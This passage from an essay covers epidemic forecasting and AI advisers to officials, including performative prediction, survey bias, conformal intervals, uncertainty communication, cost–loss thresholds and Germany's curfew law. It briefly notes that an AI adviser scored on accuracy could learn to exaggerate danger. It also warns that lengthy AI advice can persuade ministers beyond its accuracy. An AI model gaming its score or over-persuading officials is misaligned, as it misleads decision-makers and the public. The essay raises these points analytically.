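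Withdrawing a system's output leaves officials without a forecast just when they most want one. Whoever writes the rule for withdrawal should therefore decide what will replace the output, such as the raw counts with a warning, and name someone who can withdraw it without asking the people who built the system or the ministers who like its results.

### Alarms during an emergency

Error checks are least useful in a fast-growing epidemic because the true values arrive late. Suppose there are 100 hospitalisations but the first published figure is 55, about as incomplete as Germany's first figures were. Compared with that figure, a perfect nowcast would look 82% too high, and an error alarm would go off every week. Later figures are more complete, but the epidemic may be many times larger by the time they arrive.

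Input alarms go off much earlier, but they don't show whether there is a real epidemic or a change in the measurement. If searches for "fever" triple overnight, the cause could be a new virus, a television documentary or a new suggestion in the search box. Blocking unusual data would be a mistake, since a dangerous new disease would also produce unusual data.

Officials need a second source that would not change for the same reason as the first. Suppose they consider an epidemic and a news scare equally likely, and then learn that emergency departments are seeing more fever patients. Say that would happen in 90% of epidemics, and in 15% of news scares because frightening news sends some healthy people to hospital too. The odds are now six to one in favour of an epidemic. Reich and colleagues also found that digital indicators improved case forecasts mostly in stable periods, and often failed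 to improve them when cases were rising fast.

Public health measures can disturb several data sources at once. A lockdown reduces infections, but it may also close clinics and make people avoid hospitals. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) warns that both the epidemic and the observations can shift in response to an intervention, and that a model can appear misleadingly confident when its inputs are biased or delayed. *SL-BiLEM* (2026), which describes a model with a behavioural component, places the shift exactly when policy changes. Because the date of a new measure is known in advance, an agency can plan extra survey tests for the following weeks and mark the date in the data so that nobody unknowingly refits a model across it.

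### Advice that changes its own data

An adviser can itself cause the drift. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions "performative" when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. One kind is the *self-defeating forecast*, which prompts action that prevents the predicted outcome. Operators who overlook this effect will see what looks like ordinary drift, and will probably retrain the model on the newest outcomes.

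Suppose a region would have 1,000 hospital admissions a week if nobody reacted to the forecast. For every 100 admissions in the forecast, officials and the public take precautions that prevent 60:

$$\text{admissions} = 1{,}000 - 0.6 \times \text{forecast}$$

The first model, built on data from before anyone followed its advice, correctly estimates that 1,000 patients will arrive if no one takes precautions. People take precautions, and only 400 arrive. The operators conclude that the model overestimates and retrain it on this outcome. It now forecasts 400, so people take fewer precautions. The underlying danger hasn't changed, and 760 patients arrive, almost twice the forecast.

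If the operators keep retraining, the forecasts swing less and less until they settle at 625, which matches the number of admissions that follow. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* when retraining no longer changes it. They prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the penalty for errors has a suitable mathematical shape and the outcomes don't react too strongly to the model. Otherwise, the model may never settle. For example, if each additional 100 admissions forecast prevented 100 admissions, the forecasts would alternate between 1,000 and 0 forever.

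A stable forecast isn't necessarily good for patients. The forecast of 1,000 was wrong but led to only 400 admissions, whereas the accurate forecast of 625 leads to 625. This is a reason not to judge an adviser by accuracy alone, but a poor argument for exaggerating. A review also called *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes models in which inaccurate predictions reduce trust, which changes how people react to later ones.

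*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the reaction to a forecast. The forecast fell by 600, from 1,000 to 400, and then rose by 360, to 760. Dividing 360 by −600 gives −0.6, which means that each additional forecast admission reduces actual admissions by 0.6. The operators can then calculate that there would be 1,000 admissions if nobody reacted to the forecast.

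The calculation works only if nothing else changes between the rounds. If the epidemic grows and the second round would have 1,200 admissions without a reaction, 960 patients arrive instead of 760. The same division then gives −0.93, and the operators would greatly overestimate how strongly people react. Hardt notes that this method fails without further assumptions when conditions vary over time, as they do in any epidemic. Adding human behaviour to the model doesn't fully solve the problem either, because different assumptions about behaviour can fit the same data about equally well and still imply different reproduction numbers (*Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, 2026).

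Sometimes no correct forecast exists. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many COVID-19 cases is above 50%. Distancing always prevents a surge in cases, which is otherwise certain. Any forecast above 50% is therefore wrong because it leads to distancing and no surge, and any forecast of 50% or less is wrong because the surge comes.

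One solution is to forecast the outcome separately for each measure, for example many cases without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts are then correct whatever the government does. This works only if the forecast affects cases solely through the government's choice of measure. If people read the forecast and stay at home on their own, the forecast for "no distancing" will be wrong. Later data can test only the forecast for the measure the government chose.

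Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can still reward incorrect forecasts in this situation. For example, if cases are easier to predict under a lockdown, an adviser scored on accuracy could improve its score by exaggerating the danger of staying open. Human forecasters have the same incentive, but a system that its developers optimise for its score might learn to exaggerate without anyone intending it. The score should therefore also depend on how well the decision turned out, which is one of the two remedies they propose.

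Short horizons reduce the problem of forecasts changing the outcomes they predict, because a forecast published today can have little effect on next week's admissions. Bracher and colleagues concluded from the German and Polish forecasts that meaningful case forecasts are possible only at very short horizons.

### Why hurricanes are easier

AI has done much better with hurricanes. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that its model's three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the model slightly outperformed the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts 12 to 72 hours ahead (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, *Forecast Verification Report*, 2026). By early September 2026, its five-day track forecasts were up to 30% better than the official ones, according to Lowry's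 *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). In October, it correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would make landfall in the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026).

Hurricane forecasters learn quickly whether they were right. The National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours for up to five days ahead, so it can compare each one with the storm's observed position within a week. It made 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, a relatively low number. DeepMind also had records of nearly 5,000 past storms to train on, whereas epidemic modellers have data from only a few pandemics.

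Each forecast also has a baseline, a simple model called CLIPER5 that uses the storm's current motion and the usual paths of past storms but no data on the current state of the atmosphere. If CLIPER5's errors are unusually small one year, that year's storms were easy to predict. Cangialosi and colleagues caution that this comparison is less useful for a single storm.

These checks also catch failures in AI models. Lowry reports that the European weather centre's AI model predicted storms' tracks well in 2025 but badly underestimated their strength, doing worse than a simple average of past storms. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction, which cut the error to a third when its developers applied it to the 2025 storms. A consensus method called HCCA combines the best models and corrects their biases in real time.

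Hurricane forecasters still have to decide whether a sudden change in a model's output is real. DeepMind's early forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September 2026, shifted far more than the official ones. The National Hurricane Center prefers to adjust its forecasts gradually, accepting slightly larger errors so that officials don't plan an evacuation in the morning and cancel it that afternoon. It also tested the AI models before using them for operational decisions, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*.

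The other advantage is that a storm doesn't react to its forecast. If people leave the coast because of a warning, the hurricane still makes landfall in the same place, so its track is a fair test of the model. But if the model forecast how many people the hurricane would kill, a successful evacuation would make the forecast wrong.

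## How to state uncertainty to officials

Forecasters usually state their uncertainty as a range around a number. Most ranges cover only the errors that the forecaster's method can calculate, but readers can easily mistake the range for the limit of how wrong the number could be.

### 250,000 answers and an error of 17 points

In the spring of 2021, three surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. Carnegie Mellon University ran the largest with Facebook, collecting about 250,000 answers a week. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the results with the CDC's count of first doses. By mid-May, the Facebook survey was 17 percentage points too high. A Census Bureau survey with 75,000 answers was 14 points too high, and an Ipsos poll of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points.

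The usual formula gives the Facebook survey a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way, so the real error was more than 80 times the margin. The formula assumes that people who answer are like people who don't. Suppose half of all adults are vaccinated and are twice as likely to answer as the rest. Two thirds of the answers will then come from vaccinated people, so the survey will overestimate the vaccination rate by about 17 points. Collecting a million answers instead of a thousand would shrink the margin of error but leave the 17-point error unchanged.

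The statistician Xiao-Li Meng, who worked on the study, had shown earlier that a survey's error is exactly the product of three factors:

$$\bar{Y}_n - \bar{Y}_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

The left side is the vaccinated share in the sample minus the share in the population. Data quality is $\rho$, the correlation across the whole population between answering the survey and being vaccinated. The square root measures data quantity, with $n$ answers from a population of $N$ people. Problem difficulty is $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the answers in the population, which is at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no question.

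With 250,000 answers from 255 million adults, the quantity factor is about 32. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, an error of 0.17 means that $\rho$ was only about 0.0107. Most researchers would ignore a correlation that small, but here the formula multiplies it by 32. The same figures give the *effective sample size*, the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be equally accurate on average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{N-n} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2} = \frac{1}{1{,}019} \times \frac{1}{0.0107^2} \approx 9$$

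Bradley and colleagues, who also allowed for the survey's weights, estimated that its effective sample size was below 10 in April. They attribute part of the error to education. People without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and their share of the Facebook sample was nearly 20 percentage points too low. Small samples can also be inaccurate, as two of three other small or medium-sized surveys missed the CDC's figure too.

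The survey's designers objected that they had built it to spot changes and compare places, and that a steady bias does little harm to either. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, calculate that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to match the survey's ranking of the states on 27 March. This is a fair defence of the rankings, but it works less well for trends because the bias wasn't steady. The error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated the speed of the vaccination campaign. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found an average error of 37 percentage points and a median effective sample size of 2 in India, where far fewer people use Facebook. Like Reinhart and Tibshirani, they found the data more useful for measuring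 differences than levels. An adviser therefore has to say whether a range applies to a level, a change or a comparison between places.

A range can also leave out doubt about the model's assumptions. *Conformalized Physics-Informed Weak Regression for Parameter Estimation in Epidemic Models* (2026) describes a test in which treating the speed of recovery from a disease as exactly known made some intervals about twenty times narrower. The intervals contained the true values in 90.9% of simulated epidemics when the assumed speed was right, but in only 2.4% when it was wrong by up to 20%.

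### Setting the width from past errors

The German nowcasts with the best coverage based the width of their uncertainty intervals on their past errors. A forecaster can apply the same correction to almost any model without knowing how the model works.

Suppose an agency makes 100 forecasts, each giving a value that the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below, but the outcome stays below it only 75 times. *Recalibration* relabels that value as the 75% point and sets a higher value as the 90% point. In *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (2021), Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld tried this on 27 flu forecasters over nine seasons. They corrected each forecast using errors from the same time of year in other seasons, because a forecaster that reacts too slowly predicts too little flu while cases are rising and too much while they are falling. For forecasts up to four weeks ahead,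 accuracy improved for almost every forecaster.

The method assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. Rumack and colleagues corrected each season's forecasts using all the other seasons, including later ones, and none of the nine seasons was a pandemic. A new disease has no earlier seasons from which to calculate a correction.

*Conformal prediction* starts from the same idea and adds a guarantee. In its simplest form, the forecaster takes the last 100 errors and makes the interval just wide enough to have covered 95 of them. If the next error comes from the same mix, the interval will contain the outcome about 95% of the time, even if the model is poor. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) reports a test on simulated flu, where the true number of people infected by each case was known. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true number only 51% of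 the time. Across several stated probabilities, the ordinary intervals missed their intended coverage by 42 percentage points on average, and the best conformal ones missed by 4.

The guarantee fails when the mix of errors changes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, therefore adjust the interval after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma \times (\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

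Here $\alpha$ is the share of misses the forecaster aims for, and $\alpha_t$ is the setting in use at time $t$. A lower setting gives a wider interval. The term $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. The interval widens after a miss and narrows slightly after a success.

Over a long enough time, the share of misses approaches the target whatever the data, but epidemics don't last that long. Gibbs and Candès aimed for 10% misses and used a step of 0.005 in their tests, which were mainly on daily share prices. With that step, one miss lowers the setting only from 10% to 9.55%. With weekly forecasts, their formula would guarantee a miss rate within five points of the target only after about 70 years, though the method usually does better than this worst case. A step of 0.1 would shorten the wait to about four years, but two misses in a row at the start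 would produce an interval with no limits, which is useless to an official.

Both repairs respond late to a sudden change because they can widen the interval only after someone observes a miss. For a forecast made four weeks ahead, that takes at least four weeks, during which an epidemic that doubles weekly grows sixteenfold.

Correcting forecast intervals can be faster if the correction learns from other places. In *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) added a second model that predicts the next error from earlier errors in all 50 states. They tested it on four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California. During ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, the official ensemble's 80% intervals missed eight times, always because deaths were higher than forecast. The corrected intervals missed three times, close to the expected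 two. However, the test was retrospective, and errors from other states can't help the first state that a new variant reaches.

*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) presents another method, which revises its old errors as new data arrive. On artificial data, the method's coverage stayed close to the target after an abrupt change, while the standard methods did worse, but real epidemic data would have the added problem of arriving late.

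### Ranges, hedges and trust

Officials and scientists sometimes give an estimate without its range because they fear the range will reduce the public's trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one experiment, some participants read only that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and a third group read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

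Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the verbal hedge lowered it by 0.55. If trust follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the plain number will trust it more than a randomly chosen reader of the range about 54% of the time, and more than a randomly chosen reader of the hedge about 65% of the time. With no effect, both figures would be 50%. The range had practically no effect on trust in the people who produced the number, while the hedge lowered it by 0.21 standard deviations. In a further experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, a range around the unemployment rate had no detectable effect on trust.

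*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. They saw this figure alone, with a range of 10% to 34%, or with a hedge. On a seven-point scale, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points and the hedge lowered it by 0.26. Only the hedge reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

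Studies differ on how giving a range affects trust. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving a range for future COVID-19 deaths reduced trust in scientists in general. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older studies in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite. On the whole, the evidence supports publishing the range.

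But people may keep their trust because they barely register the range. In a British experiment by Kerr and colleagues, participants who read a forecast of 591 deaths a day with a range of 371 to 1,081 rated it no more uncertain than those who saw 591 alone. Van der Bles and colleagues also found that a range four times as wide did not make a number seem significantly more uncertain, perhaps because readers didn't know what width to expect. An official who sees "34% to 95%" may need to be told that this range is unusually wide.

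These experiments measured trust rather than decisions, and none tested ministers or their advisers. In practice, an agency can leave out the range altogether, as the Indian Health Service did in its guidance on Omicron.

### What "likely" means

Probability words are worse than numerical ranges, because the writer and the reader may have different numbers in mind. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One of them took it to mean that an avalanche would be triggered on 8 slopes out of 100. Some forecasters may consider even a 10% chance of an avalanche high because the result can be fatal, and an epidemic adviser could easily use "likely" the same way.

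Official definitions of probability words differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–100% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% to NATO. The food authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites experiments in which readers who had a table of definitions to hand were only slightly more consistent. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note in *Verbal probabilities* that people often ignore such guidelines. One of the formats they tested puts the numbers directly after the words, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", so that readers don't have to look them up.

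### Confident language models

A language model can write "I am 90% confident" about anything, but the statement is useful only if the model is right about nine times in ten when it writes this. Checking that requires a record of its statements and the outcomes, which language models used as forecasters don't always provide. Makkuni and Joshi told their model to return a single number for each county's hospital patients, so its forecasts had no range to check. They ran the model repeatedly, which shows how much its answers vary, but similar answers can all be wrong.

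A method's past record is a better basis for confidence than how sure the model sounds. EpiEvolve, a forecaster that records its mistakes, counts how often each of its rules has been right, which gives officials a success rate they can use, such as 71%. That rate comes from past conditions and could be too high for a new variant.

Unjustified confidence is more dangerous in a persuasive adviser. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, even when the humans had chosen their topics, prepared in advance and practised for hours. The AI was about three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations to a charity.

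The AI's advantage came mainly from producing more information, faster. When it had to write at human speed and length, coached experts could match it. The participants were not officials deciding about an epidemic, but this explanation applies to written advice too. Ten pages of well-written reasons may therefore persuade a minister without being more accurate than half a page, so a government should limit the length of an AI's advice and set its format beforehand.

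### A recommendation, a distribution or scenarios

A recommendation combines an estimate with a judgement about which mistake would be worse. A minister with ten minutes may still want one, and "keep the restaurants open" is harder to misread than "a surge is likely". But a minister who disagrees with the recommendation can't tell whether they doubt the numbers or would accept different risks. The judgement should also be made by someone voters can remove, and they can't remove a language model.

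A full distribution leaves the judgement to the minister. The imagined city's forecast was 100 to 200 new cases on the following Friday. If its clinics can handle 180, the central figure of 150 is within their capacity, but the top of the range is above it. The clinics need to know the chance of more than 180 cases, which is 12% if the forecast follows a bell curve. The American Forecast Hub collected 23 quantiles for each forecast of deaths. An analyst can use these to work out such a chance for any threshold, but few ministers would do so themselves. A distribution can also look complete while leaving out the largest error, as the Facebook survey's margin did.

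Scenarios are useful when the outcome depends on what the government does, or when nobody has a sound basis for a probability. Their weakness was clear in December 2021, when British ministers received a range of 600 to 6,000 deaths a day with no indication of how likely either end was.

The most useful single statement in a nowcast is probably the chance that the true figure is above the threshold for a decision, with the range beside it. It is short, it leaves the trade-off to the official, and anyone can score it later. Scenarios for the effects of possible measures belong in a separate document, as does any recommendation, with the name of the person who made it.

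### The 73% estimate as an advisory note

The CDC published its estimate of Omicron's share on 20 December 2021, and two days later federal advice on antibody treatments set a threshold of 20%. A note to officials on 22 December could have used only what was known by then:

> Omicron's estimated share of US infections in the week ending 18 December is 73%, and the model's 95% range is 34% to 95%. If revisions as large as last week's are normal, the range is 11% to 98%. The chance that the share is above the 20% threshold is about 94% nationally and about 71% in New England, where the estimate is 38%. Less than half of the week's data has arrived, because half of all sequences take more than 15 days, so the model has extrapolated from earlier weeks. Last week, the estimate for the week ending 11 December was 2.9%. It is now 12.6%, but one revision is too few to show what is normal. More sequences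 will arrive in about a week and could change the estimate. Case counts up to 18 December will arrive sooner. If they are still near 120,000 a day, Omicron's true share is probably much lower, because Delta is unlikely to have collapsed in a week. Laboratories may also be sequencing suspected Omicron samples first, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate does not show which patients have Omicron or how ill they will become.

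The 94% comes from a short calculation. The revision from 2.9% to 12.6% multiplied Omicron's odds by 4.8. If that is a typical revision, the standard deviation on the logit scale is $\ln 4.8$, or about 1.57. The distance between the estimate and the threshold, in standard deviations, is

$$\frac{\text{logit}(0.732) - \text{logit}(0.20)}{1.57} = \frac{1.00 + 1.39}{1.57} \approx 1.52$$

and about 94% of a bell curve lies on the near side of that point. The CDC's own interval implies a standard deviation of only about 0.91, which would have put the chance above 99%.

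Treating one revision as typical is crude, and another analyst might have chosen a smaller figure, but the method would have worked well here. The CDC later cut the national estimate to 22.5%, which is just above the threshold and outside the original range but inside the wider one. It cut New England's estimate to 11.1%, which is below the threshold. The note gave that outcome a chance of almost three in ten.

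A range of 11% to 98% may look like an admission that nobody knows, and on 22 December that was nearly true. A Boston hospital that saw this range would have had good reason to look for local test results before it stopped using a drug that worked against Delta.

Ordinary code could fill in most of the note from the data, so that a language model can't replace a range with a single rounded number or make a number sound more certain. A person who knows how laboratories choose their samples needs to fill in the last item.

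## When an estimate is strong enough to justify restrictions

An adviser may report a 45% chance that a city's hospitals will overflow, but somebody still has to decide whether 45% is enough to close the restaurants. Weather forecasters use the *cost–loss rule* for such choices. If a precaution costs $C$ and would avoid a loss of $A$ when the danger is real, it pays on average when the probability of the danger, $p$, is high enough:

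$$p > \frac{C}{A}$$

In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss from bad weather. The precaution is worth taking whenever the forecast probability of bad weather is above 10%.

Suppose that closing restaurants does 20 units of harm and a surge in hospital patients does 100. If closing them prevented all the harm from a surge, it would be justified when the probability of a surge was above 20/100, or 0.2. If it prevented only half, the threshold would be 20/50, or 0.4. A minister therefore needs an estimate of how well the measure works as much as an estimate of how likely a surge is.

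A biased estimate can reverse the decision. If the true chance of a surge is 30%, closing costs 20 plus 30% of the 50 that it can't prevent, or 35 on average. Staying open costs 30, so the restaurants should stay open. But if the model's estimates are 50% too high, its estimate will be 45%. Closing then appears to cost 42.5 and staying open 45, so the government closes the restaurants. Google's estimate of peak flu in 2012/13 had a larger bias than this. Closing them by mistake costs only 5 more on average than staying open, because the true chance was not far below the threshold, but the government will repeat the mistake if it keeps using the model.

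Even with perfectly calibrated estimates, a government that acts on a 20% chance of a surge will raise a false alarm four times out of five. Roulston and Smith (2004) show that if false alarms make people less willing to comply, the best threshold for acting is higher than the cost–loss ratio. This applies to coercive measures too, because police can enforce a curfew but can't monitor every home.

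### Unequal costs and the value of waiting

The rule adds up costs that fall on different people. Waiters may bear most of the closure's cost of 20, while people over 80 receive most of the benefit. The rule can therefore favour a closure that would ruin a small group without government compensation.

The loss of liberty is also hard to measure. Nobody knows how much a month of evenings alone harms someone who lives alone. But every threshold for restrictions implies a value for that loss. If a government closes restaurants only when the probability is above 60%, to avoid a loss of 50, it is treating the closure itself as a loss of 30 (60% of 50). If it publishes that figure, its opponents can at least dispute it.

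The simple rule also leaves out the option of waiting for better data. Suppose one more week of data would show whether the surge is coming. If it is, the government closes the restaurants then, but the epidemic has grown in the meantime. The late closure still prevents 40 of the loss in a slow epidemic, but only 25 in a fast one. The table gives the average total cost of each choice.

| Chance of a surge | Do nothing | Close now | Wait a week, slow epidemic | Wait a week, fast epidemic |
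|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 35 | 24 | 28.5 |
| 45% | 45 | 42.5 | 36 | 42.8 |
| 70% | 70 | 55 | 56 | 66.5 |

Closing at once is best only above a 67% chance in the slow epidemic, but above 44% in the fast one, which is close to the original threshold of 40%. A real week of data would resolve less uncertainty than assumed here, particularly when hospitals report late, so the table overstates the value of waiting.

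Finally, the rule minimises the average loss over many decisions. That suits a farmer who faces frost every winter, but a government may face one severe pandemic in a generation, and later decisions can't make up for a mistake that kills people or bankrupts them.

### Precaution and its critics

The *precautionary principle* holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. Two epidemiologists debated this in the health news outlet STAT in March 2020. John Ioannidis of Stanford objected that governments were making enormous decisions without reliable data. He thought the share of infected Americans who would die could be anywhere from 0.05% to 1%, and that locking down the world might be irrational if the low figure was right. He believed testing random samples of the population would provide the most valuable information.

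Marc Lipsitch of Harvard replied that enough was already known. The number of infected people and the fatality rate were both uncertain, but the number of severe cases depends on their product, and hospitals could count those cases directly. At the peak, Wuhan had so many critical patients that the same proportion of Americans would have filled every intensive care bed in the United States.

Lipsitch had the better argument about that month. The evidence from hospitals did not depend on the missing numbers, and waiting for a survey would have let infections keep doubling every few days. But Ioannidis was right that a survey was needed. A government can impose restrictions for a few weeks and use that time to test a random sample of the population.

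The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more generally that precaution can forbid every option. A lockdown also has uncertain and possibly irreversible harms, so a strict precautionary principle would rule out both imposing it and not imposing it. Defenders of early action can answer that an epidemic can grow tenfold in the time it takes to study it, while a government can lift a curfew next week. That answer holds only if the government does lift it, so it supports a short restriction on weak evidence but gives little support for extending the restriction without stronger evidence.

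### Necessity and proportionality

Human rights law sets no probability threshold for restrictions. Its main standard for them is the Siracusa Principles of 1984, which interpret the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. According to Friedman and Gostin (2023), in *Human Rights Principles in Public Health Emergencies*, a restriction must be lawful, necessary, proportionate and the least restrictive means available. Gostin helped to draft the principles.

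The text, in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, puts the burden of justifying a restriction on the state, which must judge necessity on "objective considerations" and let people challenge abuses. If a government goes further and suspends rights in an emergency, a passage that the Carter Center reproduces requires the severity, duration and geographic scope of the measures to be strictly necessary.

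A measure can pass the cost–loss rule and still fail these tests. If masks would prevent as much illness as closing restaurants, at a quarter of the cost, the closure is unnecessary however high the chance of a surge. The case is harder when the gentler measure works slightly less well. Suppose masks cost 5 and prevent 45 of the loss, while closure costs 20 and prevents 50. At a 60% chance of a surge, the average total cost is 38 with masks and 50 with closure. But if a court accepts only an *equally effective* alternative, masks don't make the closure unnecessary. The decision then depends on proportionality, that is, whether the closure's extra benefit justifies its extra burden.

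### Germany's emergency brake

Germany's "federal emergency brake" law of April 2021 automatically imposed a curfew and other restrictions on any city or district whose *seven-day incidence* (newly reported COVID-19 cases per 100,000 inhabitants in a week) exceeded 100 on three consecutive days. People had to stay at home from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., with exceptions for work, emergencies, care and, until midnight, solitary exercise. A household could meet only one other person, not counting that person's young children. The restrictions ended after five consecutive working days below 100, and the law expired on 30 June.

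The published incidence was usually too low because of reporting delays. Steiger and Kroll (2021), in *Ist die Sieben-Tage-Inzidenz als Indikator der Pandemieentwicklung geeignet?*, archived the daily figures for four weeks in late 2020. When the Robert Koch Institute published the incidence, it had received just over 60% of the latest day's cases and just over 90% of the previous day's. The national seven-day figure was about 93% complete, but in some districts it was only 70% or 80%.

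If those delays persisted in April, a district with 70% of its reports and a true incidence of 140 would have published 98 and avoided the curfew, while a neighbour with complete reports and a true incidence of 105 would have had to impose it. Steiger and Kroll warned that regular delays could keep a district below a legal threshold permanently. They found no sign that busier districts reported later, so the error depended on office routines rather than on the epidemic. *Regional now- and forecasting for data reported with delay* (2020) had already described a way to correct for delays statistically, by nowcasting the incidence in each German district.

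In *Fragen zur Corona-Politik im Frühjahr 2021* (2021), a reply to questions from members of parliament, the German federal government defends using the incidence to trigger restrictions. It says data usually take no more than a day to get from local offices to the institute, and argues that the incidence is correlated with the other relevant measures and provides a legally secure basis for timely action. The members had cited a newspaper's finding that only 234 of 401 districts published figures on Easter Monday.

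Changes in testing could instead raise the reported incidence. After the Easter holidays, Bavarian schools reopened with compulsory tests in districts with an incidence below 100. In *Eine statistische Analyse des Effekts von verpflichtenden Tests an Schulen mit Präsenzunterricht*, Berger, Fritz and Kauermann (2021) compared these districts with those where pupils stayed at home. In the first week, reported cases among children aged 5 to 11 were typically 4.5 times what the earlier trend implied, compared with 1.4 times in the districts where pupils stayed at home. Most of these children must have caught the virus during the holidays, because infections at school would not have shown up yet.

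The tests found infections that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but they also raised the incidence used to decide whether schools could stay open. If a district has an incidence of 95 and pupils account for 15 of it, finding twice as many infected pupils raises the incidence to 110, even though no more people are infected. Under Bavaria's rules at the time, that increase could have closed the schools again.

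Küchenhoff and Günther (2021), in *Stellungnahme zu COVID-19-Eindämmungsmaßnahmen unter Berücksichtigung von epidemiologischen Parametern*, told parliament that the incidence was too biased to be the main trigger for restrictions. CODAG, a group of statisticians in Munich that included Küchenhoff, preferred new admissions to intensive care. It favored a low threshold because admissions rise later than the incidence, though a lower threshold would also produce more false alarms.

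It is hard to tell how much the brake achieved. Schuppert, Polotzek and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of extended shutdown measures during the ´Bundesnotbremse´*, describe the third wave as running from March to 24 April, one day after the law took effect. Infections take days to show up in case counts, so if cases began to fall then, something else must have started the decline. The brake may still have made it steeper.

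### Why the Constitutional Court upheld the curfew

In May 2021, Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, refused to suspend the curfew but expressly left open whether it was legal (*Applications for a preliminary injunction against night curfews imposed by federal law*, 2021). The court settled that question and rejected the complaints on 19 November, almost five months after the law had expired (*Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)*, 2021).

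The judges asked whether parliament's assumptions had been tenable when it passed the law. On 22 April there were 5,049 COVID-19 patients in intensive care, more than 12% of tests were positive, and only 6.9% of people were fully vaccinated. Parliament could therefore reasonably fear for the hospitals. The judges then worked through the usual steps:

- *Suitability.* It was enough that a curfew might help. Experts disagreed about how much curfews reduce infections, but no evidence suggested that they were useless, and a curfew made it harder to visit other households at night.
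- *Necessity.* An alternative counted only if it would clearly have worked as well. Checking homes for illegal gatherings might have, but the police would have had to enter them.
- *Proportionality.* The curfew was a serious burden, and the Court called the meetings people missed "lost opportunities that can never be recovered". But it protected life and health, applied only where the incidence was high, included exceptions and lasted about two months.

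The Court also accepted the incidence as a trigger, because it gave the earliest warning and the public could easily look it up.

Under this reasoning, a law does not become unsuitable because the forecast behind it later proves wrong. Judging the law by later data would be unfair to a government that had to act before the data arrived. But the Court added that the longer a measure lasts, the less a legislature may rely on an uncertain forecast if it could have obtained better evidence. It also held that extensive curfews are permissible only in extreme danger, and that a state can't simply resolve factual doubts against the people whose rights it restricts.

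The judges gave parliament this leeway because voters had elected it to settle conflicts between important interests under uncertainty. An AI adviser has no such mandate, so a government that followed its recommendations without examining them could hardly claim the same leeway.

Modellers who had advised the Court later reviewed the whole pandemic in MODUS-COVID (2023). It concluded that Germany could have chosen other packages of measures, but that dropping one kind of measure would have required another to stop infections from growing. A model can therefore show that a package works without showing that each part was necessary. An adviser would have to compare several packages of similar strength, and somebody would have to choose who should bear the burden.

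### Red codes in Henan

During the pandemic, China gave people a coloured health code on their phones. A red code was meant only for infected people and their close contacts, according to Sixth Tone, and it shut them out of public places and services. In June 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, because the banks had frozen their deposits. *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* (Chang and Luo, 2022) reports that people who had arrived with green codes saw them turn red when they scanned in at the main railway station.

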